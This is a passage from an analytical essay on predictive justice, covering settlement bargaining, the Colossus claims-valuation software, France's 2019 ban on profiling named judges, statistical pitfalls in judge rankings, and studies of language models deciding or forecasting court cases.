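When the parties in the first example settle, they save €20,000 in legal costs, and bargaining determines how they split it. If they share a forecast of 55%, the defendant gets €19,000 of the saving in a settlement of €46,000, while the claimant gets €19,000 in a settlement of €64,000. The side that can wait longer, or knows more about what the other will accept, is likely to get the larger share.

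An insurer negotiates thousands of claims, so one bad judgment hardly matters to it, while an injured cyclist negotiates once and may be off work. The insurer also has records of what earlier victims accepted. Its files might show that people with the cyclist's injury usually settle for €11,000, although courts award €14,000. A public tool built from judgments would show only the €14,000. France has a public file of road accident settlements, but Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier call it "notoriously insufficient". An insurer can also afford several forecasting tools and show the cyclist only the lowest figure.

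A free public estimator, which DataJust was meant to become, would reduce this inequality. Insurers already know roughly what courts award, so the estimator would help the cyclist more, by showing that an offer of €9,000 was low. The Mexican experiment supports this argument but also suggests that a website may not be enough, because the workers there received a forecast of their own case in person, with someone to explain it. An estimator also would not pay the cyclist's rent during a lawsuit, so an insurer could still gain by delaying.

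### Colossus and the insurers' own figures

American insurers have used software to value injuries since the 1990s. The best-known program is Colossus, which Computer Sciences Corporation sold to insurers including Allstate. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) includes an agreement between Allstate and state regulators that describes how Colossus worked.

A claims handler entered details of the injury, treatment and likely recovery. About 10,000 rules converted these into severity points, and a curve converted the points into a range of dollar amounts for general damages, such as compensation for pain. The handler entered medical bills, lost wages and any share of fault separately. Allstate "tuned" the curve every 12 to 18 months to recent settlements in each of 119 regions.

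Colossus estimated what similar people had settled for, which may be less than a court would have awarded them. If claimants accepted low offers, those settlements could lower its later estimates and lead to more low offers.

The choice of settlements for tuning strongly affects valuations. Suppose ten people with equally severe injuries settled, eight for $10,000 and two for $25,000. The average is $13,000. If the insurer leaves out the two largest settlements, the average falls to $10,000, and every later claimant with that injury gets a valuation 23% lower.

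Regulators began a joint examination of Allstate in 2009. A New York official told PropertyCasualty360 (2010), an insurance news site, that the program had been a "black box to regulators". The examiners analysed data on nearly two million claims and did not identify "institutional issues involving underpayment". They wanted closer supervision of how Allstate chose the settlements used to tune the program, but found no evidence that it had chosen them improperly.

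This is weaker reassurance than it seems, because the regulators decided not to review individual claims files and made no finding on whether any particular claimant had received a fair sum. Allstate admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus and not to reward staff for settling above or below the program's figure. It also provided $10 million for regulators to learn how to monitor such software.

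The Consumer Federation of America's *Insurers Can Manipulate Computer Systems to Broadly Underpay Injury Claims* (2012) makes much more serious accusations. Its main author, Mark Romano, had been the Colossus specialist at Allstate and a related insurer for almost ten years. The federation cites class action testimony by a Computer Sciences executive that insurers could tune the program to target a chosen saving, such as 15% on all claims. An executive also said that some clients had saved about 19%. The federation criticised the regulators for examining only one insurer and one program.

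This evidence comes from a federation that campaigns for consumers and from testimony in a lawsuit, not from a court's findings. A saving of 19% could also mean that insurers had been overpaying. But if an insurer can choose how much to save before it values the claims, its valuations depend on its budget as well as on the injuries. Independent experts could test for underpayment by valuing a random sample of files without seeing what the insurer had paid.

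### Claims with a poor forecast

Critics also worry that forecasts will keep new kinds of claims out of court. Suppose a delivery rider wants to use a legal argument that no court has considered, with €100,000 at stake and €10,000 in costs. A forecasting tool estimates an 8% chance of winning because riders lost nearly all earlier cases. The lawsuit seems worth €8,000, less than it costs, so the lawyer advises against it. If the new argument has a 20% chance, that advice is wrong. And if every rider follows the same advice, no court will make the ruling that could correct the forecast.

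In Priest and Klein's model, the disputes most likely to reach trial are those close to the line between winning and losing. Rulings on them show everyone else where the line is. If shared forecasts lead parties to settle more of these disputes, the law may develop more slowly. A company facing hundreds of similar claims has a particular reason to settle with the claimant most likely to win a damaging precedent.

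The Mexican experiment provides only indirect evidence on whether forecasts discourage ambitious claims. Workers who saw a forecast remained very optimistic, and the extra settlements came disproportionately from cases with modest predicted sums. Neither result suggests that forecasts had this effect, but there were fewer very large awards, which is some reason for concern. The cases were also routine disputes over severance pay, so they are a poor test of how forecasts affect new legal arguments.

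Discouraging a lawsuit can also help the worker. In the court's older files, workers lost money after fees in about 40% of the cases that private lawyers had filed. An accurate forecast might have spared many of them the expense.

Developers could help lawyers tell a weak claim from an unfamiliar one by showing how many past cases a forecast uses and how closely they match the current one. An 8% chance of winning is a good reason to hesitate if it is based on 400 close matches, but not if it is based on five loosely similar cases, none of which involved the rider's argument.

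## Judicial independence and the profiling of judges

External judicial independence is freedom from pressure by people outside the courts, such as ministers, litigants and journalists. Internal independence is freedom from pressure by other judges, including the court president who assesses a judge's work. An appeal court can overturn a ruling openly and with reasons, but a senior judge should not phone a colleague before the ruling to suggest the result.

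Forecasts could threaten judges' independence both from outside pressure and from their superiors within the court. A government that supplies damages estimates can influence awards without instructing any judge, which was a concern with DataJust because the state often has to pay damages. An insurer can file a favourable estimate as evidence. Within the court, a court president who sees the software's figures can also see which judges regularly depart from them.

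### How an optional figure becomes a norm

The ministry promised that DataJust's guideline would be only advisory, and judges are also free to ignore commercial tools. Critics reply that judges would be less free in practice, because departing from a figure takes more work than accepting it. Suppose a family judge writes 90 decisions a month and would award a clearly different sum from the tool's in 30 of them. If each departure takes 20 extra minutes to justify, the judge needs another ten hours a month.

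Judges attract more criticism when they depart from the tool's figure than when they follow it. If the tool estimates damages at €14,000 and the judge awards €10,000, the claimant's lawyer has an obvious complaint to take to the court of appeal. If the loss was really worth €18,000 and the judge awards the tool's €14,000, the shortfall is also €4,000, but a lawyer who trusts the tool may advise against appealing. A cautious judge therefore has a reason to follow the figure even when it is probably wrong.

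An experiment by the École nationale de la magistrature and legal researchers in Grenoble partly supports this argument. The Union syndicale des magistrats' *Réponses à Madame Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie et Monsieur Christophe-André Frassa* (2024) describes how trainee and practising judges worked on two files, and half of the judges also received a statistical report. In a divorce case, the report put the chance that the wife would receive a compensatory payment at 97% and the average sum at €40,000. In a criminal case, it put the probability that a baby had been shaken at 57%.

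The divorce report had a significant influence. Judges used its range to set the payment, without necessarily realising it. In the criminal case, the figure had no influence, or served only to back up a guilty verdict. This experiment had the comparison group that the trials in French courts lacked, but the union does not report the average awards, so the size of the effect is unclear. The divorce report was also presented as a private expert's opinion, which is how a litigant might put such a figure before a real judge.

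In a second experiment, some trainees learned to use the divorce calculator and ran it themselves. The calculator influenced their decisions and reasoning more strongly, although they also checked its results against older calculators. The union wants training so that judges keep a critical distance from these tools. The experiment suggests that training could also make judges more willing to rely on them, though the effect may have come from running the calculator rather than from the training.

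The union adds that software built on past rulings gives precedent more weight than it has in French law, where legislation is the main source. This is true in principle, but French judges already pay close attention to the case law of the Cour de cassation.

One reply to the conformity argument is that judges have always consulted colleagues and guidelines. Some already share a spreadsheet for dismissal awards, and few people would say they have given up their independence. However, a judge can ask a colleague to explain a suggestion, and the colleague will not keep a record of how often the judge ignored it. Software can easily keep that record. Whether a tool threatens internal independence therefore depends a great deal on who can see when judges depart from its suggestions.

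Making averages visible may also protect judges. If an insurer accuses a judge of hostility for awarding €16,000, the judge can point out that most colleagues award between €12,000 and €18,000 for the same injury. A judge facing a press campaign over a supposedly lenient sentence could do the same. But this protects only judges whose decisions are near the average, and judges need independence most when they face an unusual case or a new legal argument.

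The union sets two sensible conditions, that use remain optional and that judges have a say in the systems their courts adopt. Courts could also bar anyone from using a judge's departures from a forecast to assess that judge.

### What the 2019 ban forbids

Judge profiling means analysing a named judge's decisions to describe, compare or predict how that judge rules. *Profiling of judges* (Shefet, 2020) explains that such profiles are meant to identify personal preferences and perhaps bias. France banned judge profiling in article 33 of the law of 23 March 2019.

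The text in the Journal officiel de la République française (2019) forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court registry staff with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their "real or supposed" professional practices. The ban applies to the ordinary and administrative courts. The words "or effect" make it broad, because a company could break it without intending to rank anyone.

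The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The law applies the penalties set for the offence of collecting personal data unfairly, and sanctions under data protection law can also apply.

Under Article 33, anyone can see which judge decided a case, but may not analyse that judge's decisions together to look for a pattern. Courts must remove the names of the parties and other private individuals before publication, but they remove a judge's name only if disclosing it would threaten the safety or privacy of the judge or people close to the judge.

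The ban on profiling judges was a compromise. According to the Union syndicale des magistrats, the Sénat had wanted to prevent any re-identification of judges, while the Assemblée nationale's law committee preferred to keep their names public. *Amendement No 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018) then proposed the ban, and the Assemblée adopted it. The amendment was meant to prevent rankings in which one judge appeared harsher than another, or more likely to find for women than for men.

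The ban does not mention courts or chambers, so a company can still compare awards in Lyon with awards in Caen. In a small court with only one family judge, the court's figures will be practically the same as that judge's.

Deputies from the conservative party Les Républicains referred the law to the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether legislation complies with the constitution. They argued that knowing more about judges' practices would make litigants more equal, so the ban violated equality before the law and the right to a fair trial. The Conseil rejected these arguments on 21 March 2019. It held that the legislature wanted to prevent profiling that could lead to pressure on judges or to strategic choices of court, and that the ban neither discriminated unjustifiably between litigants nor upset the balance between the parties.

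The reasoning is brief. The Conseil did not ask whether a narrower rule, such as one prohibiting commercial rankings with an exception for research, would have been enough. It also did not consider whether the ban restricted freedom of expression, an argument that the deputies had raised only against other parts of the article.

### Safety, pressure and choosing one's judge

Supporters of the ban want to protect judges from several things, the most serious being danger to them and their families. In 2025 the Union syndicale des magistrats told a ministerial working group that another parent had confronted a judge at the school gate over an acquittal, and that a second judge had been confronted on holiday over immigration rulings. Some judges work under their maiden names to protect their children.

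These incidents show why judges are worried, but a ban on statistics would not have prevented them, because someone with a grudge needs only one name and one decision. The parent at the school had seen the judge's name in the press. Safety is an argument for withholding names, which the union now wants for every judge in every kind of case. It points out that when a judge gets a name removed after publication, search engines may still show the original decision.

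Statistics could also put pressure on judges. A newspaper could call a presiding judge in a criminal court lenient because of a low imprisonment rate, even though the other members of the panel change at almost every hearing. The judge might then pass harsher sentences to avoid further criticism. The union cites SupraLegem, a website that offered to reveal each judge's tendencies, and calls its scientific basis false.

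Profiles could also help litigants to choose their judge, a practice known as forum shopping. Suppose a claim is worth €50,000 and the claimant's chance of winning, estimated from the records, is 60% before one judge and 45% before another. The difference is worth €7,500 on average, so the claimant might spend €1,000 on an adjournment that moves the case to the more favourable judge. The defendant would want the opposite, and the two sides would fight over the timetable before discussing the claim.

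The extent to which profiling leads to forum shopping depends on whether the parties can influence who hears the case. *Nouvel article 149 de la Constitution*, a Belgian presentation on judges' names, lists the limited risk of forum shopping among the arguments for publishing them. If a court allocates cases at random and refuses tactical adjournments, even a perfect profile is of little use for choosing a judge. The profile could still help a lawyer decide which arguments to stress or whether to settle.

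### What the ban costs

Courts exercise public power, and some patterns in their decisions appear only when someone groups the decisions by judge. The ban's sponsors gave the example of a judge who finds for women more often than for men. If bias were the cause, litigants would have a legitimate interest in knowing. A researcher can lawfully measure a gap in outcomes between male and female litigants across all French judges, but may not publish which judges are responsible for it.

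*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes a study in which Claire Barale and two colleagues compared three judges who granted asylum unusually often with three who rarely or never did. Members of vulnerable groups appeared disproportionately before the stricter judges, although claims by minors and by LGBT people succeeded considerably more often before the generous ones. The claims may have differed in other ways, but these figures would give a court good reason to examine how it allocates cases.

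The ban also makes it harder to evaluate forecasting tools. To find out whether a tool brings judges' decisions closer together, researchers need to know which judge made each decision. They could use codes instead of names, but ideally the courts would create the codes so that researchers never handled the names.

Opponents also argue that profiling will continue in private. An insurer with 400 cases in one court receives 400 judgments naming the judges, and its lawyers will remember who tends to be generous, an advantage that an injured cyclist with one case lacks. The Conseil constitutionnel described the ban as covering names in decisions published online, so it is unclear whether it applies to an insurer's own files. Even if it does, profiling in a company's internal spreadsheet is very difficult to detect.

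The ban protects judges better against outside pressure than against pressure from within the judiciary. Its wording covers the reuse of data, which seems aimed at outsiders. A court president who counts colleagues' decisions in the court's own system may not be reusing data as the ban means it.

### The United States and Luxembourg

In the United States, companies sell statistics on named judges. Lex Machina, which belongs to LexisNexis, shows lawyers how a judge has ruled on particular kinds of motion and how long that judge's cases usually take. LexisNexis also sold JurisData Analytics in France, where a service like Lex Machina would be a crime. Lera and colleagues could use each judge's past results to forecast American cases, which French law would probably not have allowed.

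The difference is partly political, because many American states elect their judges, and voters can hardly choose between candidates without discussing their records. French judges follow a career path inside the judiciary and never face voters. American litigants can also sometimes choose a judge without any software, by filing in a federal courthouse where one judge hears nearly all the civil cases. Open statistics make this easier, but it happens because of how the court allocates cases.

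According to the Union syndicale des magistrats, Luxembourg withholds judges' names from its published decisions for safety and to avoid the risks of predictive justice. In *Amendement No CL721*, Forteza and Belhamiti (2018) stated that no European country withheld judges' names. Both statements can be true only if Luxembourg changed its practice after the 2018 amendment was written.

Withholding names protects judges from strangers better than the French ban does, and it is easier to enforce because published decisions contain no names from which to compile statistics. But the public can no longer check who decided a case. The parties still receive the names, as the union accepts they should, so insurers and other frequent litigants would keep their advantage.

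### Does knowing the judge improve a forecast?

*The Judge Variable* is the most direct French test of whether rulings vary with the judge. Zambrano studied 18,937 appeal rulings on where a child should live after the parents separated. The law lists factors to consider but not how to weigh them, which leaves individual judges plenty of room to differ. The child went to live with the mother in 67% of the rulings, the father in 22%, and both in the rest.

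To comply with the ban, Zambrano replaced the judges' names with French dictionary words and extracted the names separately from the outcomes. A language model turned each judgment into a list of facts, such as each parent's request and the child's wishes. Zambrano fitted a separate model to the decisions of each of the thirteen presiding judges with more than 300 rulings, and a general model to 11,975 rulings by other judges.

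The best individual model scored 92.85 out of 100 on macro-F1, and the best general model scored 82.63. Comparing these scores is misleading because the models were tested on different cases. The 92.85 was measured on only 63 rulings by one judge. In a second run, the general model scored 88.59 on the same 63 rulings, and the judge's individual model scored 86.54.

It is fairer to compare the general model with each judge's own model on that judge's cases, using results from the second run:

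| Statistical method | Judges whose own model did better | Average lead of the judges' own models |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 | 5.3 points |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 9 of 13 | 2.9 points |
| Support vector classifier | 9 of 13 | 5.8 points |

The individual models did better overall, even though they were trained on far fewer rulings. Zambrano concludes that the judge's identity measurably affects the result. That may well be right, but the study's design does not rule out other explanations.

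The rulings came from only 10,306 cases because courts rule separately on each child. The facts are usually nearly the same for siblings, who probably go to the same parent. Zambrano set aside 20% of each judge's rulings for testing but does not mention keeping siblings together. If one sibling's ruling was in the training data and another's was in the test data, the judge's own model was tested on a ruling nearly identical to one it was trained on. This could not happen with the general model, which was trained only on other judges' cases.

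A model fitted to one judge's rulings also reflects the local court and the families who live nearby, so a better comparison would be with a model fitted to other judges in the same court. Some results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that each judge has a distinctive pattern. The random forest for a judge in Besançon scored 92 on the cases of a judge in Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, whose own model scored 85. With 72 test rulings, this difference may be due to chance, but so may many of the differences that favour the judges' own models.

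The parents' requests and the child's wishes mattered much more. Without them, the general random forest's score in the first run fell from 79 to 61. All the facts came from finished judgments, so the scores are weak evidence of how well either kind of model would forecast a pending case.

Zambrano cites an earlier experiment in which Medvedeva and colleagues predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. This is weaker evidence of the judges' own influence than it appears, because a judge from the country concerned normally sits in these cases. The surnames therefore partly reveal which country the complaint is against, and some countries lose far more often than others.

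In Lera and colleagues' much larger American study, everything beyond the basic facts, including the judge's record, added only three percentage points. Judges' identities therefore seem to add little to predictions based on how similar cases ended, at least across civil litigation as a whole. They may be more useful in custody disputes and other areas where the law gives judges more discretion.

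If so, the French ban probably reduces forecasters' accuracy only slightly in most cases. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, a SupraLegem developer writing as pommedeterresautee also says that judges' names did not improve the kind of analysis the site was doing. Public scrutiny is therefore a stronger argument against the ban than better forecasting.

### How small samples mislead

Even an honest profile can give a judge a false reputation. Take a judge with no leaning, who refuses half of all claims in the long run. The chance that this judge refuses seven or more of the next ten is

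(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 17%.

The numbers in brackets are how many of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten decisions contain seven, eight, nine and ten refusals. Among 100 such judges, about 17 would look harsh and another 17 would look generous, since seven or more approvals are as likely as seven or more refusals. About one would refuse at least nine claims out of ten. A ranking would put that judge at the top and could easily attract a newspaper story, although all 100 judges are identical.

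More decisions reduce the problem. The same judge has only about a 3% chance of refusing 60 or more claims out of 100, and almost no chance of refusing 70 or more. A researcher needs about 200 comparable decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a judge whose true refusal rate is 60% rather than 50%.

Few judges have that many. Zambrano's percentages imply that roughly 1,300 judges issued the custody rulings. Apart from the 13 busiest, they averaged about nine rulings each over more than a decade, so a company that profiled them all would mostly be selling chance results.

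Even in a large sample, judges' refusal rates are not comparable if the judges receive different kinds of cases. Suppose two judges both refuse 30% of well-documented claims and 80% of poorly documented ones. If four-fifths of the first judge's claims are well documented, that judge refuses 40% overall. If only one-fifth of the second judge's claims are well documented, that judge refuses 70%. After 1,000 decisions, the second judge looks far harsher, although both would treat any given claimant the same way. Random allocation would even out the mix of cases over time, but a reader cannot tell from the two percentages alone whether the court used it.

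## The difference between forecasting a judgment and giving one

Forecasts of court decisions are often wrong, which is reason enough not to decide cases with them. But forecasting tools may improve, so it matters whether a program that predicted every ruling correctly could replace judges.

### Holmes and Hart

The idea that law is a kind of forecast is much older than the software. In his 1897 essay *The Path of the Law*, Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later sat on the US Supreme Court, wrote that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He asked readers to think like a "bad man" who has no morals but wants to stay out of prison. For this man, a duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that a court will make him pay damages if he breaks it. Holmes also described a lawyer who selects facts somewhat as a developer selects data. The lawyer doesn't mention his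 client's white hat because courts will act the same way whatever the client wore.

Holmes's definition describes what clients pay lawyers for, but it describes judging badly, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The judge in the warehouse supervisor's case asks whether the employer had a proper reason for the dismissal, not what ruling will come out next week. The judge treats the rule as a reason to decide one way, and would criticise a colleague who ignored it. A judge on the highest court who applied Holmes's definition would have only their own ruling to predict, and could make any prediction come true. The definition also implies that the highest court can never misread the law, yet dissenting judges regularly say that it has.

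Holmes and Hart disagree less than this suggests. Holmes was explaining how to study law as a business, and he thought that judges themselves had to weigh competing policies, which they often did without realising it.

Replacing judges with a perfect forecaster would also cause a practical problem, because there would be no more rulings to forecast. The forecaster could only state what a human judge would have decided, and nobody could check whether it was still right.

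### The objection from reasons

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a perfect forecaster would make an unacceptable judge. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A judgment must rest on reasons for thinking it right, which the losing party can answer.
2. A forecast rests on correlations between the facts of a case and past results.
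3. A correlation of this kind is not a reason for thinking a ruling right.
4. A forecast therefore cannot justify a ruling, even if a good judge would have ruled the same way.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines a Martian physicist who predicts judgments word for word from the positions of particles, and a "syntax monster" that does the same from patterns in earlier texts. Each rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can only describe particles and the monster can only describe patterns of letters. Neither answer bears on whether Tom owes the money. A human judge might give a bad reason, but it would at least be about the debt, and Tom could reply that he had already paid.

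The monster could replace an economist who predicts markets, because the economist also relies on causes and correlations. The objection therefore applies only to decisions that need a justification.

Some lawyers make the same point about courts' authority. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) summarises a paper in which the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification for the particular case and can defend it.

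A critic could reject the first premise and accept any method that reliably produces good results. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that in many disputes the law allows more than one result, and the one the court chooses is right partly because a fair process produced it. This is probably the best part of the argument. If two rulings are equally defensible, a forecaster cannot earn trust by finding the correct one, because neither is the correct one until the judge decides.

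### A claim that used to fail

In a hypothetical case, a factory worker with damaged hearing sues the employer. Until last month, workers had to prove that the employer knew the noise was dangerous, and 950 of 1,000 such claims failed. A new statute now requires the employer to prove that it protected its staff, and this employer has no record of doing so. A model fitted to the old judgments gives the worker a 5% chance of winning, but the judge applies the new statute and finds for the worker.

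Most of the earlier claims failed under a rule that no longer exists, so a lawyer who relied on the 5% figure would give bad advice, and a judge who rejected the claim because of it would make a legal error.

The developer could try to correct the model. Suppose that 800 of the 950 unsuccessful workers lost only because they could not prove what the employer knew, and that their employers had no evidence of protection either. If the developer counts those cases as wins, the success rate rises from 5% to 85%. But somebody has to interpret the statute and apply it to hundreds of old files, which is a judge's work.

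The example is less convincing if the forecaster is perfect, because such a forecaster would have accounted for the statute and given the worker a very high chance of winning. Even so, the forecast would be correct only because the judge was going to follow the statute. An employer who asks why it lost needs to hear about the new rule and the missing records, not that it was 98% likely to lose.

The worker's claim is also fairly easy, because the legislature has supplied the answer. Eric Alston and William Lehr, whose paper appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), identify three harder kinds of case. In the first, technology or social change has produced facts that the law did not anticipate. In the second, everyone agrees on the facts, but the legal standard is too imprecise to settle whether they meet it. In the third, the judge must weigh things that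 have no common measure. An algorithm might still forecast how a judge is likely to decide such a case, but the judge needs to know how to decide it.

### Judges' real reasons

Defenders of forecasting can reply that judges' written reasons may not be their real ones. Holmes wrote that "you can give any conclusion a logical form," and he thought an unconscious preference between policies often lay behind the logic.

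In an experiment, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges a war crimes appeal and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which had no bearing on the legal issue. The difference affected the judges' decisions considerably, but they did not mention it in their written reasons. If human judges do not reveal what influenced them, it seems unfair to demand that a program do so.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that this would discredit human courts without making forecasts any more acceptable. That is true, but a government choosing between the two would want to know which is worse. A better answer is that written reasons are useful in ways a bare percentage is not, even when they are not the judge's motive. An appeal court can test them, and later litigants can hold the court to them. A judge who tries to justify a result and can't may have to change it.

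However, this answer makes the objection from reasons harder to use against language models. If written reasons serve their purpose regardless of the motive behind them, good reasons written by a program might serve it too.

### Precedent and sums of money

Judges who follow precedent also rely on past decisions, but they use the reasoning in those decisions and consider which court gave them. A single new ruling from the Cour de cassation can be a good reason to depart from 950 earlier lower-court decisions. A model that simply counts results would treat that ruling as one case among 951.

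The reply is much more convincing for damages. Nothing about the injured cyclist's suffering makes €14,000 right and €13,000 wrong. Once the judge has described the injury and the treatment, the best reason for a figure may be that similar victims received about that much. Courts should treat like cases alike, so the pattern of past awards is itself a reason here. The cyclist can also challenge that figure by pointing to a fifth operation that the other victims did not need.

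French courts may not cite a guideline as the reason for an award, but past awards may still be relevant to what an injury is worth. The objection that a forecast lacks legal reasons is therefore much stronger against forecasts of who should win than against estimates of how much a successful claimant should get.

### Forecasts that arrive before the hearing

Christopher Markou, a legal scholar at Nottingham, is worried about forecasting even when it doesn't replace judges. Legal Theory Blog's *Markou on Judged in Advance* (2026) summarises his argument, which draws on Hart and the legal philosophers Lon Fuller and Ronald Dworkin. He says all three assume that people act first and that a court later settles what the law meant for them, giving public reasons. When lawyers and companies use forecasts to choose cases, settle them and plan strategy, the forecast comes before the judgment and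 may take its place. He sees this as a loss of freedom, because people no longer have room to act first and be judged afterwards.

Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's €900 deposit because she has learned that similar tenants have a 12% chance of recovering that amount. If the tenant sees the same figure and gives up, no court considers whether the landlord was entitled to the money, so having a human judge in the courthouse does not help the tenant.

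But Holmes's bad man already asked what courts would do before he acted, and most disputes ended in settlement before there was software. Markou's argument therefore depends on how much cheap and precise forecasts change people's behaviour. The best evidence so far is the Mexico City experiment, in which forecasts led more people to settle, though most cases still did not settle on the day the forecast was given.

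Markou also says that some recent scholars welcome the change. Kieffaber (2026), for instance, argues that textualists, who believe judges should apply the ordinary meaning of a law's words, ought to accept AI judges because textualists value predictability so highly. A predictable judge helps people plan, but a program can be perfectly predictable and still apply the wrong rule.

In the 2026 Belgian doctoral thesis *La transformation digitale de la justice*, Lemaire is more concerned with the judge who consults a forecast. The judge may trust the computer too readily, so that the forecast helps bring about the result it predicted. A judge who sees a figure before hearing the parties may also begin to prejudge the case. Because judges deliberate in secret, a party may never learn of a figure that counted against them.

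Lemaire proposes that judges give fuller reasons and that the parties be able to debate the algorithm's output in court. This would work well in the hearing-loss case. If the judge disclosed the 5% figure, the worker's lawyer could reply that all 1,000 cases predate the new statute. The proposal also weakens the claim that nobody can rebut a correlation, since a party can often show why it does not apply to them.

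Debating every figure would take time, and Lemaire considers the risk that parties would use the debate to cause delay. The debate would also not make the judge forget the figure.

### Language models given judges' cases

A language model can write a full judgment, with reasons as well as a result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi discusses an argument by the American law professor Eugene Volokh that once programs write legal arguments that are persuasive enough, there will be little reason to prefer human judges for most legal questions.

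In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision was either consistent with precedent or not. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had behaved the same way, while the judges had done the opposite.

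In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) also tried several prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They told it to consider sympathy, and they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. It still followed precedent. Even when they asked for a forecast, GPT-4o answered as if they had asked for a judgment, so it mispredicted the judges' decisions. A model can evidently write legal reasons well and still predict judges poorly.

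Posner and Saran suggest that experienced judges may know when following precedent would be unjust, and that GPT-4o lacks this ability. This interpretation is generous to the judges, because the appeal depended on a question of law, and most people would want the answer to be the same whether or not the defendant was likeable.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a passenger was hurt in a car accident while getting a lift from a friend. The experiment varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. A rule might apply the law of the place of the accident, while a standard might apply the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute. GPT-5 was correct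 every time. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors of fact or law, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of Posner's April 2026 lecture.

A perfect score is most meaningful where a clear rule determines the answer. Under a looser standard, two careful judges can disagree without either making a mistake, so it is less clear that the researchers' answer is the only correct one.

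Sentences cannot be checked against a known correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark, and every model it tested came closer to that average than the judges did. The study suggests that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately than judges, but this does not follow, because the average may not be the right sentence. Suppose five judges impose 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 months. Their average is 12, and they differ from it by 2.4 months on average. A model that gives 11 months is closer to the average, but if the right sentence is 16 months, the model is wrong by five months and the judges by only four on average. The result is good evidence that the models' sentences are close to what judges usually impose, which is mostly a success at forecasting.

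Whether a judge who ignores sympathy is a better judge depends on what judging is for. *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises an article by Nathalie Smuha that takes an ideal of "poetic justice" from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. In this ideal, a good judge knows the law, recognises each party's individuality and dignity, uses imagination, and draws on emotion to understand the case more fully. Smuha thinks generative AI could help judges do this or make them worse at it, depending on how it is designed and used, and recommends tools with some built-in friction.

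On this view, feeling can help a judge notice what matters. A family judge who imagines a night-shift parent's week may see why the proposed visiting times will not work. This does not mean the judge should favour the more likeable parent, which is closer to what the war crimes experiment measured.

### How easily a good advocate sways them

A judge also has to listen to argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested whether models are too easily persuaded. It used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments in total. Twenty models, or versions of models with different settings, then acted as judges in about 24,000 trials. Each trial paired arguments from two different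 advocates, with sides assigned at random.

Since each advocate was equally likely to have either side, a judge who ignored the quality of the arguments should have found for each about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 70 trials out of 100, the result is 0.20.

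The stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, the figure rose above 90% for one judge. Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* (2026) reported the researchers' concern that AI judges would favour parties who could afford better lawyers or better AI.

A low score is not always good, because a judge who tossed a coin would score zero. Suttle and Lillis therefore ran two further tests. In the first, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between the strongest and weakest advocates. In the second, they asked each model to decide without any argument, then showed it only an argument for the side it had decided against.

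| Model acting as judge | Stronger advocate's average share of wins | Results that changed when the order changed | Results that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 70% | 27% | 82% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

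GPT-5 nano looks the least persuadable in the first column of figures, but more than half of its results depended on which party came first, so it probably could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 had similar scores, but theirs seem to reflect settled judgments.

The order effect is a more serious defect than persuadability because no legal reason justifies it. In the steadiest models, though, it may only be random variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 11% of its results when the order changed. Without any arguments, one version of it gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs of such a model could disagree in up to 15% of cases by chance.

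Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, so the study cannot show that AI judges are easier to persuade than human ones. Advocacy probably affects people too, since clients pay so much for the best barristers. The cases had also divided appeal judges, so a good argument ought to make some difference. Developers have since released stronger models, and larger models were generally harder to sway with a one-sided argument.

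### What remains of the objection

The objection that a forecast gives no reasons still applies to a program that returns only a probability of winning. It is weaker against a language model, because the losing party receives reasons and can answer them.

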